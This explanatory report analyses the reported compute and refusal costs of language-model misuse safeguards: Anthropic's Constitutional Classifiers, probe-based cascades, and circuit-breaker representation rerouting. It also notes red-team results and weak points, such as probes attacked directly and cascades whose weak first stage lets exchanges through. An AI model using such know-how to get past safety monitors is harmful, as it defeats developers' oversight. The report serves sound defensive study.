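# Reported costs of classifier and representation-level safeguards for language models

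## Two kinds of safeguard and the numbers reported for them

A misuse safeguard is a mechanism meant to keep people from using a large language model for seriously harmful ends, such as making chemical or biological weapons. Developers already train their models to decline such requests, but users can get around that training with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. Some developers have therefore added a further layer of protection, which can take two forms. One is a classifier, a separate model that checks the language model's inputs and outputs. The other is representation rerouting, which retrains the language model itself so that its processing of harmful content breaks down.

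A classifier uses computing power and sometimes blocks a harmless request, while retraining can damage abilities the developer wanted to keep. Developers usually summarize these drawbacks in two or three small numbers. The numbers for classifiers are hard to compare with those for rerouting because they measure different things.

### A classifier beside the model

Language models process text in tokens, short pieces that may be whole words or parts of words. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. A model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step, it uses its weights, the numbers set during training, to compute many intermediate values, called activations, from the text so far.

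A classifier changes none of this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Anthropic built to block information about weapons of mass destruction. It consists of two language models fine-tuned (trained further) on specialised examples. Those examples came from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is acceptable, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and which is not, such as explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. As the guarded model (the language model under protection) writes its reply, the output classifier estimates at every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. Once that estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the reply off. It cannot reverse this decision, so if one score is mistaken partway through a harmless answer,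 the user loses the rest of the answer.

Scoring token by token lets a chat product show words at once, as its users expect. Sharma and colleagues therefore require a usable safeguard to keep the extra computation and the latency (the delay before a reply) reasonable, to avoid holding up the first token, and to rarely stop legitimate requests. Their abstract gives figures for the extra computation and the extra refusals, but not for the delay.

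*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next version, which replaces the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier that scores the reply together with its prompt. To save money, a probe screens all traffic first and passes only suspicious exchanges to this larger classifier, an arrangement called a cascade. The probe is a very small classifier that takes the guarded model's own activations as input. It adds almost no computation because the guarded model has to compute those activations anyway.

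A system can respond to a flagged request by passing it to another model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which Anthropic says has less biological capability. Anthropic runs these checks on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

### A change to the model itself

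Representation rerouting (RR) fine-tunes the language model itself and involves no second model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as one of a family of techniques called circuit breakers. The method trains a finished model on harmful and harmless text to change its activations (the "representations") on the harmful text. Training pushes those activations away from their direction in the original model until the old and new directions are at right angles. It also penalises any distance between the old and new activations on the harmless examples, which form the retain set. The emphasis shifts gradually from the first aim to the second. If a user later gets the model to begin a harmful answer, its activations no longer support continuing it, and the answer breaks down.

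The method requires a small amount of extra computation, all of it before deployment. Zou and colleagues trained each of two models, with seven and eight billion weights, for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. They write that a developer can then run the altered model "without additional computational burden".

From the start, Zou and colleagues argued for the method partly on the grounds that input and output filters are cumbersome and resource-intensive. Sharma and colleagues counter that classifiers are easier to deploy because they require no change to how a developer fine-tunes the guarded model. They also doubt that methods that work on a model's internals can, on their own, protect against jailbreaks as well as classifiers do.

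When counting costs, the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system belongs with the classifiers, even though it works on activations, as rerouting does. Zou and colleagues make the relevant distinction between reading representations and controlling them. They also tested their own probe, which halted the reply when it detected harmful content and left the model's weights unchanged.

### Why the cost reports differ

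When a classifier does not fire, the guarded model's reply is the same as it would be without the classifier, so there is little reason to test the model's knowledge again. The classifier does add compute, and it prevents some requests from getting a full answer. Classifier papers therefore report refusals and inference overhead, which is the extra compute needed to run the safeguard as a percentage of the compute needed to run the guarded model alone.

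A rerouted model has zero overhead, so an overhead figure would not help a buyer evaluate it. But the altered weights are used in every reply, including replies about cooking or tax law, and the retain set can cover only a sample of what people ask. The model may therefore have become slightly worse at something. Zou and colleagues check for this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

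This division has exceptions. Zou and colleagues also counted refusals on 500 requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues also used MMLU questions, but to measure how often their classifier safeguard blocked harmless technical questions, not how many the model answered correctly. An MMLU result can therefore indicate lost knowledge in one paper and unnecessary refusals in another.

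### Refusals, false positives and thresholds

A refusal can come from the guarded model, which may decline a request because of its own training, or from a classifier that stops the prompt or the reply. The two can look much alike to the user. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on how much of a measured refusal rate is due to the guardrail, separates them and argues that the guardrail's share can vary, whether the refusals count as a benefit or a drawback. Anyone who runs the system can record which component acted. Without that record, a refusal rate for the whole system doesn't show how much the classifier added.

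The refusal rate, or flag rate, is the share of all requests that the system stops, rightly or wrongly. Stopping a harmless request is a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is a false negative. Suppose that a classifier checks 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful (the numbers are invented):

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9 | 1 (false negative) | 10 |
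| Harmless requests | 11 (false positives) | 979 | 990 |
| All requests | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The refusal rate in this example is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Google's developer documentation defines the false-positive rate as the share of harmless cases that the classifier gets wrong, which here is 11 out of 990, or 1.1%. Precision is the share of stopped requests that were harmful, which is 9 out of 20, or 45%. More than half of the stopped requests were therefore harmless, even though the classifier stopped only one in 90 harmless requests.

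The gap widens when harmful requests are rarer. With one harmful request in 1,000 and the same error rates, the false-positive rate stays at 1.1% but precision falls to about 7.5%. Traffic to a general chat product is presumably closer to this case, since few people ask about nerve agents. A low refusal rate limits the share of all requests that a system stops by mistake, because it includes those mistakes, but it doesn't show what proportion of the stopped requests were mistakes.

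All of these rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier acts. Lowering it catches more harm but also stops more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues designed an early prototype, including its thresholds, to put robustness first, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. In several of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues first set the threshold so that a classifier stops 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and then measure how well it resists attack. A refusal rate is therefore partly the developer's choice, and it is hard to judge without knowing how many attacks the system catches at the same setting.

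### Percentage points and percentage changes

Because the reported figures are so small, it also matters whether a change is given in percentage points or in per cent. Statistics Finland's *Per cent vs percentage point* gives the example of inflation dropping from 3% to 2%, which is a fall of one percentage point but of 33.3 per cent. The first number is the difference between the two rates, and the second is a percentage change, calculated by dividing the later number by the earlier one, subtracting 1 and multiplying by 100 (Eurostat, *Glossary:Percentage change*, 2021).

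Sharma and colleagues report that their classifiers raised refusals by an "absolute" 0.38%, or 0.38 percentage points. For example, if the unguarded model refused 2% of requests, the guarded one would refuse 2.38%. Anthropic's summary for a wider public, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), omits the word "absolute" and reports a 0.38% increase in refusal rates. A reader could easily mistake that for a relative increase, which would raise the 2% to only 2.0076%.

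The figures for the two generations of the system are also not directly comparable. The 2025 figure is the difference between refusal rates with and without classifiers, while the 0.05% that Anthropic gives for its 2026 system is a single rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* nevertheless compares them and reports an 87% drop, the percentage change from 0.38 to 0.05.

A change in a benchmark score can also be reported in points or as a percentage of the original score. Rerouting lowered the MMLU score of Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B from 65.6 to 65.0, a drop of 0.6 points, or about 0.9%.

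### The headline figures

| Year | System | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Representation rerouting, applied to Llama-3-8B | MMLU score from 65.6 to 65.0 | Zou and colleagues |
| 2025 | Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% inference overhead | Sharma and colleagues |
| 2025 | Constitutional Classifiers | +0.38 percentage points of refusals on production traffic (requests from real users) | Sharma and colleagues |
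| 2026 | Constitutional Classifiers++ | About 1% inference overhead | Anthropic |
| 2026 | Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% of production traffic flagged | Cunningham and colleagues |

What each of these numbers measures and leaves out depends on its formula, whose requests the developers counted, and which version of the system they ran.

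## How the 23.7% compute overhead was calculated

Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% overhead from Anthropic's API prices rather than measuring hardware use. They describe the method in an appendix to their paper. They counted the tokens that the guarded model and its two classifiers process in an average exchange, priced those tokens at the rates Anthropic charges API customers, and divided the classifiers' cost by the guarded model's cost.

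The 23.7% figure is a ratio of prices, although Anthropic's announcement presents it as a rise in compute cost and Cunningham and colleagues call it a 23% computational overhead. It equals the ratio of computation only if each model's price is proportional to the computation it needs.

### The token counts

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 exchanges from production traffic on Claude.ai. Inputs to the guarded model averaged 19,322.88 tokens and its replies 607.22, or about 32 input tokens for each output token. At 3.5 characters per token, the average input was about 68,000 characters, far longer than a typical question. The inputs were probably this long because a chat model's input normally includes the earlier turns of the conversation and any attached documents.

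The guarded model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model. The input classifier processes the prompt and generates a single token as its classification. The output classifier processes the reply and generates no tokens, because an added layer converts its activations directly into a score. Together, the classifiers process all of the guarded model's input and output but generate almost no tokens. This keeps their cost low because Anthropic charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

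### The formula

If *N* is the number of input tokens and *M* the number of output tokens, the calculation is:

overhead = (*c*<sub>in</sub> × (*N* + *M*) + *c*<sub>out</sub> × 1) ÷ (*g*<sub>in</sub> × *N* + *g*<sub>out</sub> × *M*)

Here *c*<sub>in</sub> and *c*<sub>out</sub> are the classifier's prices per input and output token, and *g*<sub>in</sub> and *g*<sub>out</sub> are the guarded model's. The appendix refers to Anthropic's API prices without printing them, but the company's announcements from the period give them. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) keeps that price for the October version and, in a note added on 3 December 2024, sets Haiku's at $0.80 and $4. For an average exchange, these prices give:

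| Step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model reads the prompt | 19,322.88 | $3.00 | 5.797 |
| Guarded model writes the reply | 607.22 | $15.00 | 0.911 |
| **Guarded model, total** | | | **6.708** |
| Input classifier reads the prompt | 19,322.88 | $0.80 | 1.546 |
| Input classifier writes its verdict | 1 | $4.00 | 0.0004 |
| Output classifier reads the reply | 607.22 | $0.80 | 0.049 |
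| **Classifiers, total** | | | **1.595** |

Dividing 1.595 by 6.708 gives 23.8%. The published 23.7% is slightly lower, possibly because someone truncated the result instead of rounding it. The close match suggests that the calculation used these prices. Haiku's launch prices of $1 and $5, which Anthropic charged for about a month, would have given 29.7%.

The input classifier adds about 23 percentage points of overhead, 97% of the total, and the output classifier adds only 0.7. The output classifier seems useful enough to justify that overhead. When Sharma and colleagues tested their earlier prototype on a sample of prompts from people trying to break it, the input classifier cut the share of successful attacks from about 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The prototype used larger classifiers, but by the same formula its output classifier would still have added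 less than three percentage points of overhead.

The formula includes both classifiers and a full reply in every exchange, although a blocked prompt needs no reply. This hardly matters when the classifiers stop well under 1% of ordinary traffic.

### Untrained classifiers as a comparison

Sharma and colleagues compared their system with a simpler one, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself acts as the classifier. It receives written instructions but no further training. They tried this in three versions:

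- Zero-shot: the classifier sees only the instructions.
- 32-shot: it also sees 32 labelled examples.
- Chain-of-thought: it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

The fine-tuned Haiku classifiers had the lowest overhead in the comparison. With the paper's token counts and Sonnet's prices, the formula gives an overhead of 89.2% for the zero-shot and 32-shot versions and 99.9% for the chain-of-thought version, which would roughly double the cost of running the model. The chain-of-thought input classifier generates 232.52 tokens on average, and the output classifier generates 250.46.

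Almost all of the gap between 89% and 24% overhead comes from using a smaller model. A Haiku classifier with the same instructions but without fine-tuning would also add about 23.8%. Fine-tuning makes the small model effective enough to use, and the fine-tuned Haiku classifiers resisted attacks better than any of the Sonnet versions.

Each exchange reaches the classifier inside a wrapper, a fixed text that describes the task and contains any examples. Since the wrapper never changes, a provider can process it once, store the result and reuse it, which is called prompt caching. Sharma and colleagues assume that a cached wrapper adds no overhead, so the calculated overhead is no higher for the 32-shot version than for the zero-shot one. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, however, customers paid a tenth of the normal input price each time they reused stored text.

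This makes little difference for the Haiku classifiers, since an 800-token wrapper would add only about 0.1 percentage points. Thirty-two examples can be much longer. If each were 1,000 tokens long, the upper limit Sharma and colleagues set in a related experiment, the cached examples would add almost 29 percentage points across the two classifiers, bringing the overhead of the 32-shot version to about 118%.

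### Other kinds of traffic

The average exchange on Claude.ai may differ greatly from another product's traffic. Sharma and colleagues publish no figures for other traffic, so all the variations below were calculated by putting different token counts into their formula.

The guarded model costs $3 per million prompt tokens and the classifier costs $0.80, an overhead of 26.7%. For reply tokens, the guarded model costs $15 per million, but the classifier still costs $0.80 because it only reads them, so the overhead is 5.3%. Apart from the negligible cost of the classifier's verdict, the overhead of any exchange lies between these two figures and rises with the share of the guarded model's bill that comes from reading. In the Claude.ai sample, that share was 86%.

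| Exchange (invented except for the sample average) | Input tokens | Output tokens | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, longer answer | 200 | 600 | 6.7% |
| Input and output of equal length | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.9% |
| Average in the Claude.ai sample | 19,323 | 607 | 23.8% |
| Long document, short summary | 100,000 | 500 | 26.1% |

The published 23.7% is therefore close to the maximum overhead for this pair of models when all input is charged at full price. A service that mostly answers short questions would have less than a third of that overhead.

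The appendix reports average lengths without any measure of spread, and a few very long documents among the 1,000 exchanges could shift the average input length considerably. The table also gives some reassurance that this would change the overhead only slightly. The formula would give 21.6% if the true average input were half as long and 25.1% if it were twice as long.

### Caching the conversation

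Caching the conversation itself changes the result much more. A chat program usually resends the whole conversation with every new message, so most of the input is text the model has already processed. If 90% of the input is cached and that portion costs a tenth of the normal price, the cost of an average exchange with the guarded model falls from 6.7 cents to 2.0 cents.

If the classifier caches the same text, its bill also falls, and the overhead is about 17%. This is lower than 23.8% because writing now makes up a larger share of the guarded model's bill, and the classifier adds the least overhead to writing. If the classifier instead reads the full conversation at the normal price every time, its bill stays at 1.6 cents and the overhead rises to about 79%.

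These figures leave out the extra 25% Anthropic charged for storing text in the cache. If that surcharge applies to the new tenth of the input, the figures become about 18% and 74%.

A classifier should be able to reuse the conversation in this way. The template that Sharma and colleagues print for their input classifier puts the fixed instructions first, then the conversation, then a closing question, so two successive turns begin with the same text. They say they assume efficient classifiers with optimisations such as prompt caching, but their 23.7% matches a calculation in which neither the guarded model nor the classifier saves anything by caching the conversation.

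The percentage overhead also depends on how much the guarded model costs to run. In the 79% case, the classifier costs the same as before, and the overhead more than triples only because the guarded model has become cheaper. A developer with a fixed budget may care more about the absolute cost of 1.6 cents.

### Whole replies and streaming

For simplicity, Sharma and colleagues calculated the compute overhead as if the output classifier ran once on each finished reply, instead of scoring it token by token.

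The classifier stores its intermediate activations, so it processes each token only once. If it instead started again from the beginning of the reply after every new token, it would process about 185,000 tokens for a reply of average length, and the total overhead would be about 243%.

Even so, reading tokens one at a time can use hardware less efficiently than reading a whole text in parallel, which is a common reason for charging more for output than for input. A rough test is to price every token the output classifier reads at Haiku's output rate of $4 per million instead of $0.80, which raises the overhead from 23.8% to 26.7%. The simplification is therefore probably minor for Claude.ai, where replies are short compared with inputs. It would matter a lot for a service with short prompts and long replies. With 200 input tokens and 600 output tokens, the overhead would rise from 6.7% to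 26.7%.

### The size of the two models

The prices of the classifier and the guarded model affect the overhead more than any of these details. The next table uses the same Claude.ai token counts in every row and changes only the models. Anthropic has published the overhead only for the combination in the second row, and the other rows are calculations.

| Guarded model (input/output price per million tokens) | Classifier (input/output price per million tokens) | Overhead |
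|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($3/$15) | Claude 3 Haiku ($0.25/$1.25) | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($3/$15) | Claude 3.5 Haiku ($0.80/$4) | 23.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($3/$15) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($3/$15) | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 ($15/$75) | Claude 3.5 Haiku ($0.80/$4) | 4.8% |

The third row is for the early prototype, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its announcement, Anthropic says only that this prototype used a lot of computational resources. Moving the classifiers to Haiku cut the estimated overhead by almost three quarters.

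Shrinking the classifier to save compute makes it less effective. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes, with the same data and settings, and found that the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at a fixed limit on false positives. The 7.4% in the first row is therefore the overhead of a weaker classifier, and there is no evidence that it would protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet equally well.

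The last row shows the opposite effect. The same Haiku classifiers cost 1.6 cents per exchange whichever model they are used with, but Opus 4 costs five times as much to run as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentage overhead falls to a fifth of what it was. A developer can thus report a much lower overhead after applying the same safeguard to a more expensive model.

### What a list price hides

A list price includes a profit margin, which outsiders don't know. If both models' margins are the same in proportion to their costs, the ratio of prices equals the ratio of costs. Otherwise the estimate is off. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic sold Haiku at twice what it cost to run and Sonnet at four times. The real overhead would then be about 48%, or about 12% if the margins were swapped.

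Some evidence suggests that Haiku's price reflected more than its running cost. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, notes that the model cost four times as much as its predecessor, and quotes Anthropic's explanation that the increase was meant "to reflect its increase in intelligence". A month later, Anthropic cut the price by a fifth. That cut alone lowers the estimated overhead from 29.7% to 23.8%, even though the classifier does the same work.

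Speed also affects price. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announces the lower price and a faster version of the model, offered on Amazon's cloud service at the old price of $1 and $5. A developer whose classifiers had to keep up with a fast guarded model might have had to pay the higher rate.

Part of the reason is batching. A processor can handle many requests together, which lowers the cost of each one but makes some users wait. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists three December 2026 input prices for the same model, Claude Fable 5.2: $4 per million tokens for jobs that can wait, $8 for normal use and $16 for a fast mode. A classifier that has to approve a prompt or reply before the user sees the answer can't wait for a cheap batch, so its cost depends on how many live requests the developer can group together.

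Providers also need enough processors for their busiest hours, so some processors sit idle the rest of the time. List prices presumably cover this spare capacity. Because the classifiers check every exchange, they are busiest when the guarded model is busiest. A developer who reserves separate processors for the classifiers also pays for them at quiet times, and the token count doesn't include that expense.

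Finally, list prices change quickly. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 and $1 and $5 for Haiku 4.5 (*Claude Model Pricing*, 2026). At those prices, a pair of Haiku 4.5 classifiers guarding Fable 5.1 would have had an overhead of 8.9% on the Claude.ai token counts. By December, Anthropic was charging $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2 and $0.10 and $0.50 for Haiku 5.5, which it recommends for tasks such as classification. The same calculation for these two models gives 1.1%, but the overhead would be higher with prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, which cost five times as much on Haiku 5.5. Overheads from different years are therefore hard to compare unless the developer also reports token counts or measured computation.

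The formula still estimates what a similar safeguard would add to the bill of a company that rents both models through an API, because that company pays list prices, margins included. The company can replace the Claude.ai averages with its own token counts and caching discounts. Outsiders can also check the result, which they could not do if it were based on confidential hardware data.

Anthropic's researchers have given different assessments of whether a 23.7% overhead is acceptable. Sharma and colleagues described it as moderate and compatible with practical deployment. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the overhead, together with the refusal rate, had made the system less viable to deploy.

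## How later classifiers brought the compute cost down to about 1%

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four versions of the safeguard and reported the compute each used as a percentage of the first version's. The first version is their own implementation of the previous generation, which has separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Compute relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries |
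|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (two classifiers) | 100% | 18.7 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier (production version) | 3.5% | 5.1 |

The 3.5% is a share of the old safeguard's compute, so it is not an inference overhead and can't be set beside the 23.7%.

The last column matters because a developer can always save compute by using a weaker classifier. It counts attacks by red-teamers (people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses) that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The figure for the production version is imprecise because it is based on one such attack in about 198,000 attempts, but there is no sign that the systems that use less compute are easier to break.

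### One classifier for the whole exchange

The first change replaced the output classifier, which processed only the reply, with an exchange classifier that processes the reply together with its prompt, because a harmful reply can look harmless on its own. This cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half but increased compute by 50%.

That increase in compute presumably comes from a larger classifier or a less efficient way of running it. The number of tokens doesn't obviously explain it, because the two old classifiers together processed every token once, and a single exchange classifier processes the same tokens.

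### The cost of a cascade

Almost all exchanges are harmless, and many are so plainly harmless that a weak model can clear them. The average cost of a cascade per exchange is:

cost = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *r* × *c*<sub>2</sub>

Here *c*<sub>1</sub> is the compute cost of the first check, which runs on every exchange, *c*<sub>2</sub> is the compute cost of the second check, and *r* is the share of exchanges that the first check escalates to the second.

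In the two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half the compute of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that average, so any large further saving had to come from reducing the first stage's compute.

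When the first stage of a cascade flags a harmless exchange, the user normally notices nothing and the developer pays for a second check. Anthropic points out that the first stage can therefore have more false positives than a classifier that refuses requests by itself. OpenAI's systems also begin with a cheap filter, but it looks for a sensitive topic, while Anthropic's looks for attempted jailbreaks.

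### How the probe works

The production version replaces the small first-stage model with a probe. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which computes activations from those of the previous layer. To score the current token, the probe multiplies each activation from every layer at that token by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

The system then smooths the scores, so that one odd token in a harmless reply doesn't trigger a second check. During training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the scores of the last 16 tokens. In deployment they use a running average that blends each new score into the previous average. They chose it for convenience, because the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

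Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving low scores to harmless sentences at the start of a harmful exchange, and would push it towards uncertainty about openings that appear in both harmful and harmless exchanges. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest. This barely penalises low scores on a harmless opening, but still heavily penalises a confident false alarm. In their tests, more attacks succeeded when they left out either the weighting or the smoothing, and the results were worst when they left out both.

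In the worked example, the guarded model has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. One multiplication and one addition for each activation make 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with about four billion weights, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many, so *c*<sub>1</sub> is zero for practical purposes.

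Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers. They set every classifier in the comparison to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than the small model that had served as the first stage of the cascade, and almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a reason not to let it refuse requests on its own.

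When an exchange reaches the second stage, its final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the Haiku 4.5 classifier's score. The two tend to make different mistakes, and in the same tests the combination stopped more attacks than either alone. It also did better than a combination of two separate classifiers, which uses more compute. Including the probe's score takes no extra compute because the probe has already run.

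### The 2025 study of re-used activations

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had tried the idea a year earlier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), they examined how much of a classifier's computation the guarded model has already done. They looked only at prompts, partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens and partly because a prompt classifier processes the same text as the guarded model, which makes computation easy to share.

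They trained their detectors on about 70,000 artificial prompts. Half sought information about biological weapons and half were harmless. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers from smaller models in the same family as the guarded model, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that red-teamers had used to get a harmful reply. The score was the share of harmful prompts caught, averaged over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with extra weight on the low rates that a real product needs.

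| Detector | Assumed extra compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a running average over tokens | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the running average |
| Guarded model with a retrained copy of its last layer | 4.25% | Similar to or slightly above a separate classifier costing 25% |

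The probe on the average of all tokens did badly on long prompts because a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average. The running average avoids this because the detector uses its highest value anywhere in the prompt. The retrained layer is a side branch, and the guarded model still uses its original last layer to write replies, so its answers don't change. Retraining more layers, up to 16, didn't clearly improve the results.

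Cunningham, Peng and colleagues could not publish the model's architecture, so the figures in the cost column for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative. The comparison may also understate how well the separate classifiers can perform, because a developer who planned to run a small model on all traffic would train it on far more data than these classifiers received.

They also tested the detectors as the first stage of a cascade whose second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model. The best combinations cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance. By the cascade formula and their assumed compute costs, a tenfold saving requires the running-average probe to escalate at most 9.9% of harmless prompts. The limit for the retrained layer is 5.75%, because that layer uses almost half of the compute budget before the second stage runs. The probe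 was therefore the better first stage when the whole system had to use less than 5% of the guarded model's compute.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that their results rely on prompts from red-teamers who were attacking other classifiers on other models and knew nothing about the probes. Someone who attacks a probe directly might do much better, particularly since the probe is part of the model under attack. A cascade adds another risk, because exchanges that the weak first stage clears never reach the strong classifier. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites the study as evidence that a cascade keeps most of a language model classifier's performance while using little more compute than a probe, which is a fair reading for fixed test sets.

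The 2026 work largely addresses the caveat. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the complete production system, with rewards of up to $35,000, and none found a method that worked on all eight test questions. However, the comparisons between individual probes and classifiers still come from a fixed collection of old attacks.

### How much of the saving came from the design

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the production version in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. The classifier processed about 110 exchanges for each one the system would have stopped.

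The paper's abstract reports a 40-fold reduction in compute for the production version compared with the single exchange classifier, which used 50% more compute than its predecessor. Compared with that predecessor, the reduction is about 29-fold.

Part of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software for running them, rather than from probes or cascades. The team made both changes when it moved from the single exchange classifier to the two-stage cascade, and compute fell by a factor of 5.4, from 150 to 27.8. The updated second-stage classifier alone accounts for a threefold saving, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade.

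The published figures also allow a rough check on that split. The cascade uses 0.43 times as much compute as its second stage would if it read everything. Since the cascade's compute is 27.8 on the table's scale, the second stage's would be about 64. The production version gives the same result, since 5.5% of 64 is 3.5. By this estimate, the old classifier used 2.3 times as much compute as the updated one, not three times. The difference may come from rounding or from a different basis of comparison.

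Whichever figure is right, newer models and better software reduced the compute needed by a factor of two or three, and running the classifier on only a small part of the traffic reduced it by a factor of 14 to 18. A developer who already runs an efficient, up-to-date classifier on all traffic can expect only the 14- to 18-fold reduction from adding a probe.

### Where the 1% comes from

Multiplying the 2025 system's 23.7% overhead by 3.5% gives 0.83%, which rounds to the 1% in Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic may have reached its figure this way, but it has published no calculation, and its wording suggests a separate estimate. It says the system adds roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", which implies a projection. The 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the shadow deployment was on Sonnet 4.5, so neither provides a figure for Opus 4.

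The multiplication is unreliable because it assumes that the previous generation in the 2026 comparison had the same overhead as the 2025 system. The 2026 paper compares compute with a new implementation, whose refusal rate was also quite different. The two papers may also measure cost differently. The 23.7% comes from list prices, and Haiku 4.5's list price is a quarter higher than Claude 3.5 Haiku's. If Claude 3.5 Haiku was still the baseline, prices alone would put the new second stage at about 125 on the table's scale when it reads everything, but the published figures imply 64.

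Applying the 2025 price formula to the new system gives another check on the 1% figure. The next table uses the 2024 Claude.ai token counts, treats the probe as free, and assumes that a Haiku 4.5 classifier, at $1 per million input tokens, runs on 5.5% of exchanges.

| Guarded model (input/output price per million tokens) | Estimated overhead |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 ($15/$75) | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 ($3/$15) | 1.6% |
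| Claude Haiku 4.5 ($1/$5) | 4.9% |

The estimate for Opus 4 is only a third of Anthropic's. To reach 1% at these prices, the probe would have to escalate about 17% of Opus 4 exchanges. Perhaps it does, or perhaps Anthropic based its figure on actual computation or longer conversations. In all of these calculations, the overhead for a large or medium-sized model is still somewhere around 1%, far below 23.7%.

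In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a higher figure in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), writing that for some models the classifiers are "close to 5% of total inference costs". That total includes the classifiers, so the figure corresponds to an overhead of about 5.3% over the cost of running the model without them. He doesn't name the models or the version of the safeguard.

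Older versions of the classifiers would fit the cost Amodei described. The 2025 pair of Haiku classifiers would add about 4.8% to the cost of Opus 4 at list prices, and the two-stage cascade would add about 6.6% (27.8% of 23.7%) to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026) dates the rollout of the cheaper system to earlier in 2026, so Amodei may well have been describing what Anthropic was paying before the change. The difference matters to him because he worries that competing companies will drop their classifiers to save money, and they would save less by dropping one that costs 1%.

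### When more traffic needs a second check

The probe uses almost no compute, so the production system's compute use is nearly proportional to the share of traffic it escalates. The next table scales the published figure of 3.5%, at an escalation rate of 5.5%, to other escalation rates. The last column multiplies each result by 23.7%, a step with the weaknesses already described.

| Share escalated | Compute relative to the previous generation | Approximate overhead |
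|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 5.5% (shadow deployment) | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 13% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 32% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 64% | 15% |

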